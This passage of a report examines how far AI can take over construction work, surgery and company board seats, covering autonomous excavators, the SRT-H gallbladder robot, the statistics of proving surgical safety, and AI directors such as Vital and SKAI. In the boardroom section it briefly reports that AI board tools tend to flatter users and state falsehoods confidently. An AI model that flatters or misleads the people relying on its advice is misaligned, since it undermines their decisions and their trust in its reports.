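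In smaller studies, results depended heavily on training and on the task. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with extra pretraining scored 82.5% on long tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without it, though the researchers ran only ten trials per task. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5, an older relative of π0.7, averaged 24% on tasks it hadn't trained on. Even on familiar tasks, its success rate ranged from 100% at taking meat off a grill to zero at fitting a part onto a square peg. Much of construction also consists of fitting parts together, and those parts are usually heavier.

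### Excavators with nobody in the cab

Digging is better suited to current robots because the machines already exist, the motions repeat, and a bucketful of earth doesn't have to land in an exact spot. Bedrock Robotics, which former Waymo engineers helped found in 2024, adds sensors and a computer to ordinary excavators.

In November 2025 Bedrock Robotics announced that its machines had moved over 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock on a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest. People supervised the excavators and drove the trucks that the machines loaded. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that Bedrock's customer, the contractor Sundt Construction, said it planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in all. Sundt's project manager said Bedrock's machines made up about 10% of the equipment use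 on the site.

In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics' excavators began working without supervisors in their cabs. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, an earthwork site of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a project of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. The machines clear ground, make rough cuts and prepare for foundations. A site manager sets the plan, and the software chooses the excavator's movements, monitors progress and contacts a person if the machine gets stuck.

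Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) reports that customers have been paying for autonomous excavation since mid-August. Bedrock says its machines need no barriers around them because they stop when a person comes too close and wait until the area is clear. Crews still organise access, truck movements and maintenance. One of Bedrock's customers has yet to test the machines on trenches, which have to follow an exact line and depth.

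An empty cab is a real advance, since nobody is in the seat to take over the controls. But the volumes Oitzman lists are totals for whole sites, and the robots may be moving only a small part of them. The 65,000 cubic yards came from the supervised period, so they don't show how the machines perform alone. The most useful figure would be how often an excavator needs human help. If it needs help once a day, one person could oversee a whole fleet, but if it needs help every ten minutes, the contractor would still need an operator for it, working from an office instead of the cab.

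Other companies have automated similar jobs:

- A wheel loader from the company Actor fills a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah, as Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes. The company specifies that there is no operator "inside the machine", which leaves open whether someone is watching from outside.
- The engineering firm Bechtel has used excavators from Built Robotics to dig trenches for solar farms in Texas, and autonomous pile-drivers on other projects, according to ENR. In New York state, small driverless loaders from the company Moog delivered solar panels to the crews installing them.
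- An autonomous excavator from the manufacturer Develon worked on a live site for the first time in 2026, as reported in MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction*.
- Spot, a four-legged robot, walks around sites at night and records their progress. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026) describes how software from its partner FieldAI lets Spot explore without a map and spot hazards such as blocked exits. The companies say this cuts inspection time by more than 90%. Spot doesn't build anything.

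Thibault (2026) observes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines that do one repetitive job have had the most success so far, although this is starting to change. Even the large excavators mostly do one kind of work, outdoors and with plenty of room.

### A data centre from site choice to commissioning

A data centre needs almost every building trade, so it shows how much of a project these machines cover. Suppose a company plans to build one in 30 months and it takes 36. The durations in the table are invented, and for simplicity each stage starts when the one before it ends.

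| Stage | Months | Closest autonomous demonstration | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site choice and permits | 12 | General AI agents that search records and draft applications | Negotiate for land and electricity, answer objections, approve the plans |
| Earthworks | 4 | Bedrock's excavators with empty cabs | Set the plan, drive trucks, maintain and rescue machines |
| Foundations | 3 | Autonomous pile-drivers; TyBot, a robot that ties reinforcing bars | Place the bars, build the moulds, pour and finish the concrete |
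| Steel | 4 | Shimizu's Robo-Welder, which welds columns on site | Lift, align and bolt the beams, set up the welder |
| Electrical and mechanical work | 10 | Hilti's Jaibot, which drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan | Hang equipment, pull cables, join pipes, make the connections |
| Testing | 3 | AI control of cooling in some of Google's working data centres | Start each system, cut the power on purpose, find and repair faults |

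The demonstrations cover less of the work in later stages of construction. Bedrock's machines can do most of the digging on a suitable site, but a robot that drills holes in ceilings does only a small part of an electrician's job. The example for the testing stage isn't really construction, because Google's system adjusts equipment that people have already installed and checked.

Digging around the clock would save at most two months out of 36. A Sundt director told ENR that digging on the company's site already went on for 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Running the excavators nonstop could at most double those hours, and only if the trucks and their drivers could keep up. Finishing the earthworks early would still help, because no later stage can start until they are done.

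Electrical and mechanical work takes much longer and suits robots much less. Cables bend and tangle, each room is slightly different, and several trades share the same cramped space. The work also has to be done very reliably. If the building has 20,000 connections and a robot gets 99% of them right, someone has to find and repair 200 faults, some of them behind finished walls. At 80%, π0.7's best rate on unfamiliar tasks, there would be 4,000 faults.

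Unexpected site conditions cause a different problem. If the excavator hits rock where the survey showed clay, its software can stop the machine and contact a person. Someone then has to decide whether to blast the rock, redesign the foundation or move the building. Each choice affects the permit, the steel order and the electricians' start date. An AI agent could work out many of these consequences quickly, and perhaps better than a tired engineer. But it can't check the rock unless someone drills a sample, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the floor cracks.

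The final tests also combine thinking with physical work. Engineers install large heaters that draw as much power as the servers will, then disconnect the mains to see whether the batteries and generators take over. Software can run the sequence and compare thousands of readings, but a person has to open up a generator that fails to start.

### Whether better AI will quickly produce better robots

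People who expect fast progress argue that construction lacks robot intelligence more than it lacks machines. Contractors already own excavators, and a company can copy a better model to every machine overnight. In *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware*, O'Shei (2026) expects retrofits like Bedrock's to spread faster than newly designed robots for the rest of the decade, partly because site mechanics already know how to service the machines.

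AI can also help make robots more intelligent. Agents can write simulators, sort recordings and test new training methods, as they do for language models. Figure reported that its robots' success rose predictably with the amount of pretraining data. If that continues, companies could improve their robots by collecting more data, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

General language models might control robots directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which language models operate a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. If this approach works on real robots, each new language model could improve robots without long periods of teleoperation.

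The most ambitious version of this argument is that robots could build robots. Almond, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models, wants its two-armed robot to build itself one day. After four days of data collection and retraining, the robot could smooth the rough edges of some small spacers used in its own assembly. This is a tiny part of the work of making a robot, but a factory that automated enough of that work could expand with few extra workers.

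How much this matters depends on how quickly production can double. O'Shei reports that Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, aims to have at least 100 autonomous machines in commercial use by 2027. Going from 100 machines to 100,000 takes about ten doublings, which would take five years if the number doubles every six months, or 20 years if it doubles every two years.

Those who expect slower growth point out that a company can't copy a gearbox in minutes, as it can an AI model. Building more robots takes more motors, bearings and batteries, and eventually more factories to make them. Those factories need their own permits, concrete and electricians. A superhuman AI might design a robot that needs fewer rare parts, but someone would still have to build and test it.

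Bedrock's progress shows how physical work can delay software. The company says it can fit its system to an excavator within a day. But in August, according to Oitzman, it was still using only new machines that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters. It expected to be working on partners' machines by the end of the year. O'Shei says that reaching Sofman's target will require machines that can cope with mud and constant vibration without an engineer on site for every shift.

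The variety of physical tasks also slows progress. Physical Intelligence is developing models meant to work with any robot, but even it writes that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company". Companies testing its models run into different problems, such as a part landing in the wrong position or an ingredient slipping out of a scoop, and fix them by collecting more demonstrations and training again. Some also had network problems because the model ran in a distant data centre, which would be a serious drawback on a remote site. Investors are still optimistic. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October.

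Each forecast could be right about a different kind of machine. Diggers and loaders already exist and their software is improving quickly, so the number of autonomous ones could grow as fast as companies can equip and support them. A robot electrician needs better hands, far more data and much higher reliability, and better AI would speed up only part of that work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model in November. The model is meant to improve dexterity and reliability together, which suggests that its developers also regard both as unfinished.

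Builders could also change the building to suit the robots. Factories can assemble whole electrical rooms and deliver them by truck, and a robot works much better at a fixed bench than on a ladder in a half-finished corridor. This would resemble electrification, where the large gains came after owners rearranged their factories. Prefabrication could move much of the ten months of electrical and mechanical work off the site, though people would still have to connect the rooms to each other. It wouldn't shorten the wait for permits, and concrete would still need about four weeks to reach its design strength.

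### AI that directs human workers

AI might not need robots to build things, because it could direct human workers instead. A site manager decides who lays the pipes and when, orders the parts and notices when something is wrong. An AI agent could do this by studying scans from the robot Spot every night and sending each crew its instructions by phone in the morning. Millions of skilled people can already climb ladders and wire cabinets, so on this argument AI could start building long before factories had made enough robots.

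The possible gains are large. Oitzman reports that large construction projects take 20% longer than planned on average and go 80% over budget. In the data centre example, removing a 20% overrun would save six months, three times as much as digging around the clock. Good management couldn't save all of that, because some delays come from bad weather or clients who change their minds. But crews also lose time waiting for parts that nobody ordered, and an agent could check every order daily.

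An agent managing a construction project would have to stay in charge for years. Even over six days, current agents have trouble judging when a plan has failed and how much effort each part of a project deserves. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study wasted only computing time and a few thousand dollars. The same kind of mistake on a building site could send 200 people to install pipes in the wrong place. For now, it is safer for the agent to propose each day's plan and for an experienced manager to approve it.

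Directing workers also doesn't increase their number. Sofman told ENR that many construction jobs "just don't get done" because there aren't enough workers. Bedrock expects the shortage to get worse, and Oitzman's article gives an estimate that more than 40% of the industry will retire within five years, though that is hard to reconcile with the same article's figure that only 20% of construction workers are over 55. AI could help by guiding less experienced workers through unfamiliar jobs, much as Physical Intelligence's staff talked a robot through using an air fryer.

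Instructions from an AI agent through a headset would help most when a worker lacks knowledge, such as which valve to close first. They would help less with manual skills. Oitzman reports that people need five years or more to master an excavator, and instructions could not replace that practice. Workers would also need to be free to refuse an instruction that looked dangerous, and the agent would have to treat a refusal as information about the site, since an electrician who won't open a cabinet may have noticed that it is still live.

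## Whether AI can take a surgeon's role

A surgeon makes decisions, as a site manager does, but she also carries them out with her own hands. Suppose a 70-year-old man with a weak heart has gallstones that hurt a few times a year. His surgeon first has to decide whether to operate, since he might be better off living with the pain than risking an anaesthetic. If she goes ahead, she plans the operation and performs each step. If his anatomy turns out to be unusual, or he starts to bleed, she has to change the plan within minutes or seconds. Afterwards she answers for the result to him, her hospital and possibly a court.

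Researchers have made by far the most progress on carrying out the steps of an operation. Much of their work is on gallbladder removal, probably because it is common and its steps usually come in the same order.

### Six levels of autonomy

Most surgical robots make no decisions. The best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, copies the hand movements of a surgeon who sits at a console. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy to distinguish such machines from ones that act on their own. Recent reviews such as *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* still use these levels, though the definitions vary slightly. The table mostly follows those in a January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

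| Level | Name | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Hand-held instruments |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Steadies or guides instruments that the surgeon controls | Da Vinci |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a specific subtask under supervision | Robots that place guide wires in the spine |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Carries out whole tasks while a surgeon watches, ready to step in | Experimental robots that stitch or clip tissue in animals |
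| 4 | High autonomy | Carries out a whole procedure with minimal help | Laser eye surgery, on some counts |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | None |

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a similar scale. According to the thoracic review, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at level 1 and 6% are at level 3.

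Reviewers disagree about how to rate some familiar machines. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial robots at level 0. *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery at level 4, because the laser cuts by itself once the surgeon has set the parameters and fixed the eye in place. But the laser only follows a programme that the surgeon approved. It gets a high rating because the scale mixes how much a machine does with how much it decides.

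### From marked tissue to instructions in words

The best-known earlier robot for soft tissue was the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). In 2022 its developers reported that it had sewn together the cut ends of the intestine in live pigs through small incisions. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* puts the number of pigs at four and reports that STAR spaced and sized its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. But Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* notes that STAR needed specially marked tissue and rigidly followed a sequence of steps its engineers had written in advance.

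In July 2025 a team from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical published *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., 2025), which describes a da Vinci robot that learned the steps from examples. Two neural networks control the robot. The high-level network selects the next action and outputs it in words, and the low-level network turns those words into movements.

Every three seconds, the high-level network receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that surgeons put inside the body. It produces three outputs:

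- s, the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- k, a correction, such as "move right arm to the right"
- c, a flag that is 1 if the robot needs to correct itself and 0 if it doesn't

The low-level network receives only one instruction, g:

g = k if c = 1, and g = s if c = 0

It combines g with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the two instruments, then produces about two seconds of movement for the robot's arms.

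If the gripper closes on empty space beside the gallbladder, the next images show the miss, so the high-level network sets the flag to 1 and produces a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". Once the gripper is in position, the network returns the flag to 0 and repeats the instruction to grab the gallbladder.

Both networks learned by copying people. The team recorded more than 16,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In some of them, according to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grip, and then showed how to recover. If a network is trained only on good performances, one small slip can put it in a situation it has no training for. Using words also lets a surgeon intervene by speaking, much as Physical Intelligence's staff talked a robot through using an air fryer.

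*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot copied demonstrations by two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, rather than by surgeons. Using research assistants makes the data cheaper to collect, but the robot could learn from them only the movements of one phase, and none of a surgeon's wider experience.

### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The test covered the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal. The robot had to grip the gallbladder, then clip and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. Each tube needed three clips before the robot cut it. The researchers divided this into 17 tasks: one grip, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position, where a person could load a new clip or change the tool.

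SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight pig organs not seen in training. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. Its high-level network predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. A five-minute run would include 100 predictions of the next step, so about three would be wrong. The robot still completed every task, so it could evidently recover from most of its mistakes.

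The conditions were much easier than in a patient. The organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. When Hansen and colleagues collected the training data, a third robot arm held the organ upright, the camera stayed still, and people had already cleared the tissue around the two tubes. In an operation, the surgeon has to clear that tissue and work out which tube is which, because cutting the main bile duct by mistake is one of the worst errors she can make. Hansen and colleagues also excluded the roughly 10% of organs whose tubes crossed or branched abnormally, an abnormality a surgeon may discover only once the operation has started.

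Medical Brief's *AI surgical robot performs gallbladder op autonomously* (2025) reports that Axel Krieger, who led the research, compared SRT-H to a self-driving car that can "navigate any road, in any condition". This comparison goes well beyond what the test showed. The robot coped when the researchers changed its starting position and used dye to make the tissue look bloody, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. But dye changes only how the tissue looks, while a real bleed calls for a new goal, such as finding the vessel and pressing on it, or opening the abdomen. SRT-H's corrections came from 18 kinds of movement, all meant to return it to the original plan.

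### What eight successes can prove

If a robot fails in a fraction f of operations, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after eight successes, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)⁸ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A robot that fails in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, eight successes in a row therefore rule out a failure rate above 31%, but not a lower one.

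Counting tasks instead of operations doesn't lower the upper limit on the failure rate. SRT-H completed 136 tasks without a failure, which puts the limit at about 2.2% per task. But each operation requires 17 successful tasks in a row, and 0.978¹⁷ is about 0.69, so the upper limit per operation is still about 31%.

| To show a failure rate below | Operations needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
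| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the second requirement from 299 operations to 473. These figures also assume that future patients resemble the test cases, so 299 successes on organs with normal anatomy would be little evidence of success on abnormal ones.

Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* that bile duct injuries are serious but uncommon. If surgeons injured the duct in 0.3% of operations, a randomised trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot doubled the rate. Researchers can learn faster by also counting the slips that can lead to injuries, such as nearly clipping the wrong tube. These slips are more common than injuries, but a robot could make few of them and still make the most serious ones.

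### Living tissue

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on live rabbits. They attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon practising and performing appendix removal on four rabbits. They trained a network on 849 of these recordings, then used it to control two robot arms in tests on four other rabbits.

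The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it gripped and lifted the appendix and cut it with an electric current in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety system stopped the arm before the network could act, and people finished the operation by hand. All four survived the following week. With so few animals, the true success rate could be as low as 25%.

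The robot could make the cut, but the surgeon put the instruments in place and pressed a key to tell the network which of four phases it was in. Yee and colleagues had trained another network to recognise the phase from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. They blame a change of endoscope, because the new images didn't resemble the ones in training.

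The researchers also compared 31 designs in simulation and found that copying surgeons more closely could make a robot less safe. When they let training change more of the network's image-processing layers, its predictions fitted the recordings better, but the share of simulated runs in which the instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Developers therefore have to test a surgical network by having it operate, because predicting accurately what surgeons did doesn't establish that it is safe.

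Surgical data may soon be less scarce. Most keyhole surgery in the United States is still done by hand, and hospitals usually keep only the video. *SurgVIL* (2026) estimates the instruments' movements from such videos and uses them to train a robot. Yee and colleagues report that this method misjudges positions by 6 to 12 millimetres. In their simulations, a depth error of 2.7 millimetres was enough to make the robot fail to lift the appendix most of the time. The archive of videos is very large, but for now robots can probably learn the order of the steps from it better than the exact movements.

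Other robots have performed individual steps of surgery in living animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel.

Humanoid robots have also operated on pigs, in a study published in July 2026, but surgeons controlled them throughout. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two gallbladder removals, one by a humanoid with a human assistant and the other by two humanoids side by side. The surgeons had to recalibrate the robots several times, and the operations took much longer than with specialised robots. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reports that the investigators think clinical use is years away.

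The trial shows that general-purpose hands can hold ordinary surgical instruments precisely enough for this operation. Each humanoid weighs 60 pounds (27 kilograms), compared with about 1,800 pounds for a specialised system, so hospitals could fit one in much more easily. Each operation a surgeon performs through such a robot could also provide recordings for training an autonomous one.

### What robots do by themselves in patients

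The surgical steps that robots perform autonomously on patients mostly involve bone, teeth and eyes. *Surgery 4.0* describes orthopaedic robots that have for years cut bone by themselves after a surgeon approved the plan. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that plans an implant's position from a scan, follows small movements of the patient's head, drills the hole and inserts the implant. Such robots are the exception even in bone surgery. According to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, most spine robots only hold a guide while the surgeon drills.

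Bone is easier for a robot to operate on than soft tissue because it keeps its shape. A plan made from a scan still fits the next day, and the robot mainly has to locate the bone. A gallbladder changes shape whenever someone touches it, so the robot has to keep revising its plan.

The thoracic review found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients. In October 2026, *From the operating room to the cloud* still described the evidence for autonomous surgical steps as mostly preclinical, meaning it comes from animals and laboratory models.

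A new cataract robot is an intermediate case. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Performs World-First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) describes its first human trial, in which a surgeon controlled the robot to complete operations on ten patients. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that AI identifies the tissues inside the eye and helps guide the robot's arms, and that more automation is likely as the AI improves. Developers could automate other operations in this way, one movement at a time, with no clear point at which the robot takes over.

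### Advice before and during the operation

AI could make some of a surgeon's decisions without performing the operation. *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026) describes a system that recognises actions such as clipping and knot-tying in videos of several kinds of operation. The system passes the actions it recognises to a vision-language model, which suggests what the surgeon should do next.

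In one gallbladder operation, the model's output described the duct and artery as clearly exposed and suggested clipping them. That is the normal next step, but the output wrongly described clipping as "an essential stage of securing CVS". CVS, the critical view of safety, is a clear view of both tubes that surgeons try to get before they clip anything, so that they don't clip the wrong one. A model that gets this order wrong could still give the right advice in an ordinary case, but its advice could be dangerous when the view is poor.

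Recognising danger is also harder to learn than recognising actions. Clipping appears in almost every video of a gallbladder removal, while bile duct injuries appear in very few. A useful warning system must also avoid raising too many false alarms. Suppose three operations in 1,000 are dangerous, and a system catches 90% of them but also gives a false warning in 5% of safe operations. It will give about 50 false warnings for every three true ones, and surgeons may start to ignore it.

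Deciding whether to operate is harder still, because hospital records show only one outcome for each patient. Suppose surgeons have seen 100 men like the one with gallstones and a weak heart. They operated on the 20 fittest, and one of them had a serious complication. An AI trained on those operations would put the risk at 5%, even if the risk would have been 20% for the 80 men whom the surgeons turned away. The AI would also need to know what happened to those 80 without surgery.

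Human surgeons learn from the same one-sided experience, so this doesn't mean that AI must always be worse. An AI could follow far more patients than any surgeon sees, and randomised trials can provide a fairer comparison for both. But much of the decision depends on what the patient wants. Two men with identical scans may reasonably choose differently if one minds the pain more. An AI could ask about this, perhaps more patiently than a busy surgeon, but it would still have to judge whether the patient understood the risk he was accepting.

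### Approval and liability

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot. For many devices, it can get clearance by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This process suits an existing surgical robot, such as the da Vinci, with a better camera. A robot that chooses where to cut has no close predecessor, so the FDA would probably want a fuller review with clinical trials. Lee and colleagues argue that regulation has not kept pace with robots' growing autonomy.

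Regulators would probably give permission one step at a time, which fits the gradual introduction that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The FDA might first clear a robot only to clip the tubes, after a surgeon has confirmed the view. American law also lets companies get advance approval for specific software changes, which makes routine updates easier. Like a language model that learns after release, a robot that kept learning from each patient would be much harder to approve.

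If a robot cuts the wrong duct, the patient could sue the surgeon or the hospital for negligence, arguing that the patient was unsuitable for robotic surgery or that they supervised the robot badly. The patient could also sue the manufacturer, arguing that the robot was defective. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive makes the second claim easier by explicitly counting software as a product. But a robot with a known failure rate of one in 1,000 will sometimes fail even when it performs exactly as its maker described, and courts would have to decide whether such a failure is a defect or a risk that the patient accepted.

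A supervising surgeon might not have time to prevent a robot's mistake, even if the law held her responsible for it. SRT-H's low-level network produces about two seconds of movement at a time, and a cut may take less than a second. Supervision is more meaningful if the robot has to stop for permission before doing anything irreversible. Yee and colleagues' robot could not switch on its cutting current unless it passed five checks, including an interlock controlled by the operator.

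Patients also want a surgeon in the room. All the participants interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be there even if the robot did the operating. They might change their minds if robots built up a long safety record, as passengers did about lifts without attendants.

### If the robot were good enough

If a company built a robot that could remove gallbladders as safely as a good surgeon, it might need the trial described earlier to prove it, with 7,800 patients in each group, or 15,600 in total. American surgeons remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, according to Hansen and colleagues, so the trial would need only about 2% of a year's patients. Fifty hospitals could enroll them in a year at six patients a week each, though smaller and slower trials would have to come first. For an operation that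 surgeons perform only 1,000 times a year, a trial of that size would take more than 15 years.

The need for proof would therefore delay autonomous surgery by some years for common operations, and is a much more serious obstacle for rare ones. But hospitals sometimes adopt new techniques without proof. Sheetz and colleagues report that robot-assisted gallbladder removal, with the surgeon in control, became more than 30 times as common in the United States over a decade. Yet recent evidence suggests it causes more bile duct injuries than ordinary keyhole surgery. Some surgeons think the injuries come mainly from colleagues who are still learning, but hospitals adopted the technique before this was settled. An autonomous function could spread in the same way, especially if it arrived as an update to a robot that hospitals already owned.

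No such robot exists yet, so lack of ability is a tighter limit than lack of proof or permission. Evidence from animals suggests that robots will learn to clip, cut and stitch long before they can choose the patient or deal with a bleed. A surgeon might then supervise several operating rooms and step in when a robot needed help. If she covered five rooms and each needed her a tenth of the time, two or more would need her at once about 8% of the time. She would also take over the hardest cases with less practice than surgeons have now, because the robots would do the easy ones.

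## Whether AI can take a seat on a company board

A company director's work consists of reading, talking and deciding, all of which a language model can at least attempt. An AI director therefore faces different obstacles from a robot surgeon, which also needs manual skill.

Suppose a ferry company's chief executive wants to buy a rival. The managers run the boats and prepare the case for the purchase. The board decides whether to go ahead, how much debt the company can bear and, if the purchase goes badly, whether to replace the chief executive. In *It's tough being a director*, a speech he gave as head of Australia's company regulator, Longo (2026) explained that managers run a company from day to day, though people often expect the board to do it, and that a director's business is risk.

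Directors owe their company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests above their own. A director who approves the purchase of a rival without reading the accounts breaches the duty of care, and one who secretly owns shares in the rival breaches the duty of loyalty. The company or its shareholders can sue over either breach, and in Australia the regulator can too. But courts in many countries won't punish an honest, informed decision just because it turned out badly, a protection called the business judgment rule.

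Longo described a case about money-laundering risks at the casino company Star Entertainment. In March 2026 a judge found that the company's former chief executive and former top lawyer had breached their duties, and cleared the non-executive directors. The judge still warned that directors can't excuse themselves by saying they had too much to read.

An AI could read a thousand pages of board papers in minutes, so it would not need that excuse. However, Bana and Julka (2026) point out in *The rise of AI board members* that a board gets almost all its information from the executives it is meant to supervise. An AI could check the ferry company's papers against old minutes, public accounts and rivals' prices. It would have much more trouble learning what nobody had written down, such as the chief engineer's belief that the rival's boats are rusting, which the engineer has given up mentioning.

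### The natural-person rule

In most countries a director must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. Corporate laws in the United States require this, according to *Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025). Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies has the same rule. In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is an individual. That wording allows a company to fill another seat, but an AI is neither a company nor an individual, and *Bot on board?* (Stevens & Bolton, 2026) confirms that English law doesn't allow an AI director.

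Most European legal systems also bar a board from handing any management authority to an AI, according to Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026). An AI may still advise the board or observe its meetings without a vote.

Daeenabi wants American law to let companies appoint AI directors alongside people and organisations. He argues that AI directors could help in ways that people can't, that the usual justifications for the rule fail, and that companies' freedom to design their own boards fits American ideals. He also thinks the legal change would be simple. The freedom argument is the weakest, because a bad board also harms people who never agreed to it, such as the ferry company's crews and passengers.

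*Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews a more cautious proposal by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li. Under it, AI systems would hold a minority of the seats as independent directors, who are meant to have no ties to the managers. The law would require a certain number of human directors, limit the AI's term, define its voting rights and let shareholders sue it.

An AI director has the advantage of having no friendship with the chief executive to protect. But somebody has to choose it, train it and decide which documents it sees. If the managers do that, it could easily be less independent than a human director who is friends with them. Li recognises this problem and wants impartial programmers and a wide range of data. Heminway, who sits on boards and advises them, admires Li's article but wouldn't yet raise the idea with any of her own boards.

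### The systems already in boardrooms

In 2015, 45% of technology executives in a World Economic Forum survey expected AI directors to be common by 2026, according to Longo. So far there have been only a handful, and most of them can't vote.

| System | Organisation | Position | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital (2014) | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong | Disputed | Analyse biotech investments, with something close to a veto |
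| Aiden Insight (2024) | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Observer | Follow live discussions, analyse and recommend |
| Alice Ing (2024) | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales | Adviser | Advise the board using property data |
| SKAI (2025) | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | Independent director, as a pilot | Vote, according to the fund |
| Unnamed agent (2026) | Lloyds Banking Group, London | Pilot tool | Help plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings |

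Bana and Julka report that Vital earned voting rights on investments, but Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, writes that it had no vote because Hong Kong law didn't permit one. According to Kole, the other directors instead agreed not to make any investment Vital didn't support. Kole's version seems more likely, and it would give Vital more power than an ordinary seat. If five people and an AI each have one vote, the AI can change the result only when the people are almost evenly split, whereas an AI with a veto can stop an investment that all five want.

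Aiden Insight, which the technology firm G42 developed with Microsoft, gives the board real-time analysis and suggestions during meetings. It has no vote and no duty to the company.

Some products on sale in 2026 are called "AI board members", but Stevens & Bolton found that directors mainly use them to prepare, by summarising papers, testing assumptions and looking for omissions. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes more adventurous uses. At one company that makes frequent acquisitions, a director asks the AI to argue against every deal so that no colleague has to. One chief executive asked the software company Diligent whether its board bot could cost half as much as a couple of his directors, and said he would happily replace them with it.

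Asking AI for the opposing case is probably the best of these uses. Stevens & Bolton warn that such tools tend to flatter people and to make false statements confidently, so a chief executive who asks one whether his plan is good may learn very little. Birchall also reports that some boards have used AI to break a deadlock. If four directors want to buy a rival company, four don't, and all agree to follow the AI's recommendation, that recommendation in effect decides the vote, even though the AI has no seat on the board.

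### Kazakhstan's voting director

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns large parts of the country's economy. In October 2025 it presented an AI system called SKAI to the country's president as a voting "digital independent member" of its board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It is built on a Kazakh language model and runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's companies. The fund that SKAI is supposed to oversee therefore supplies its information and controls the machine it runs on.

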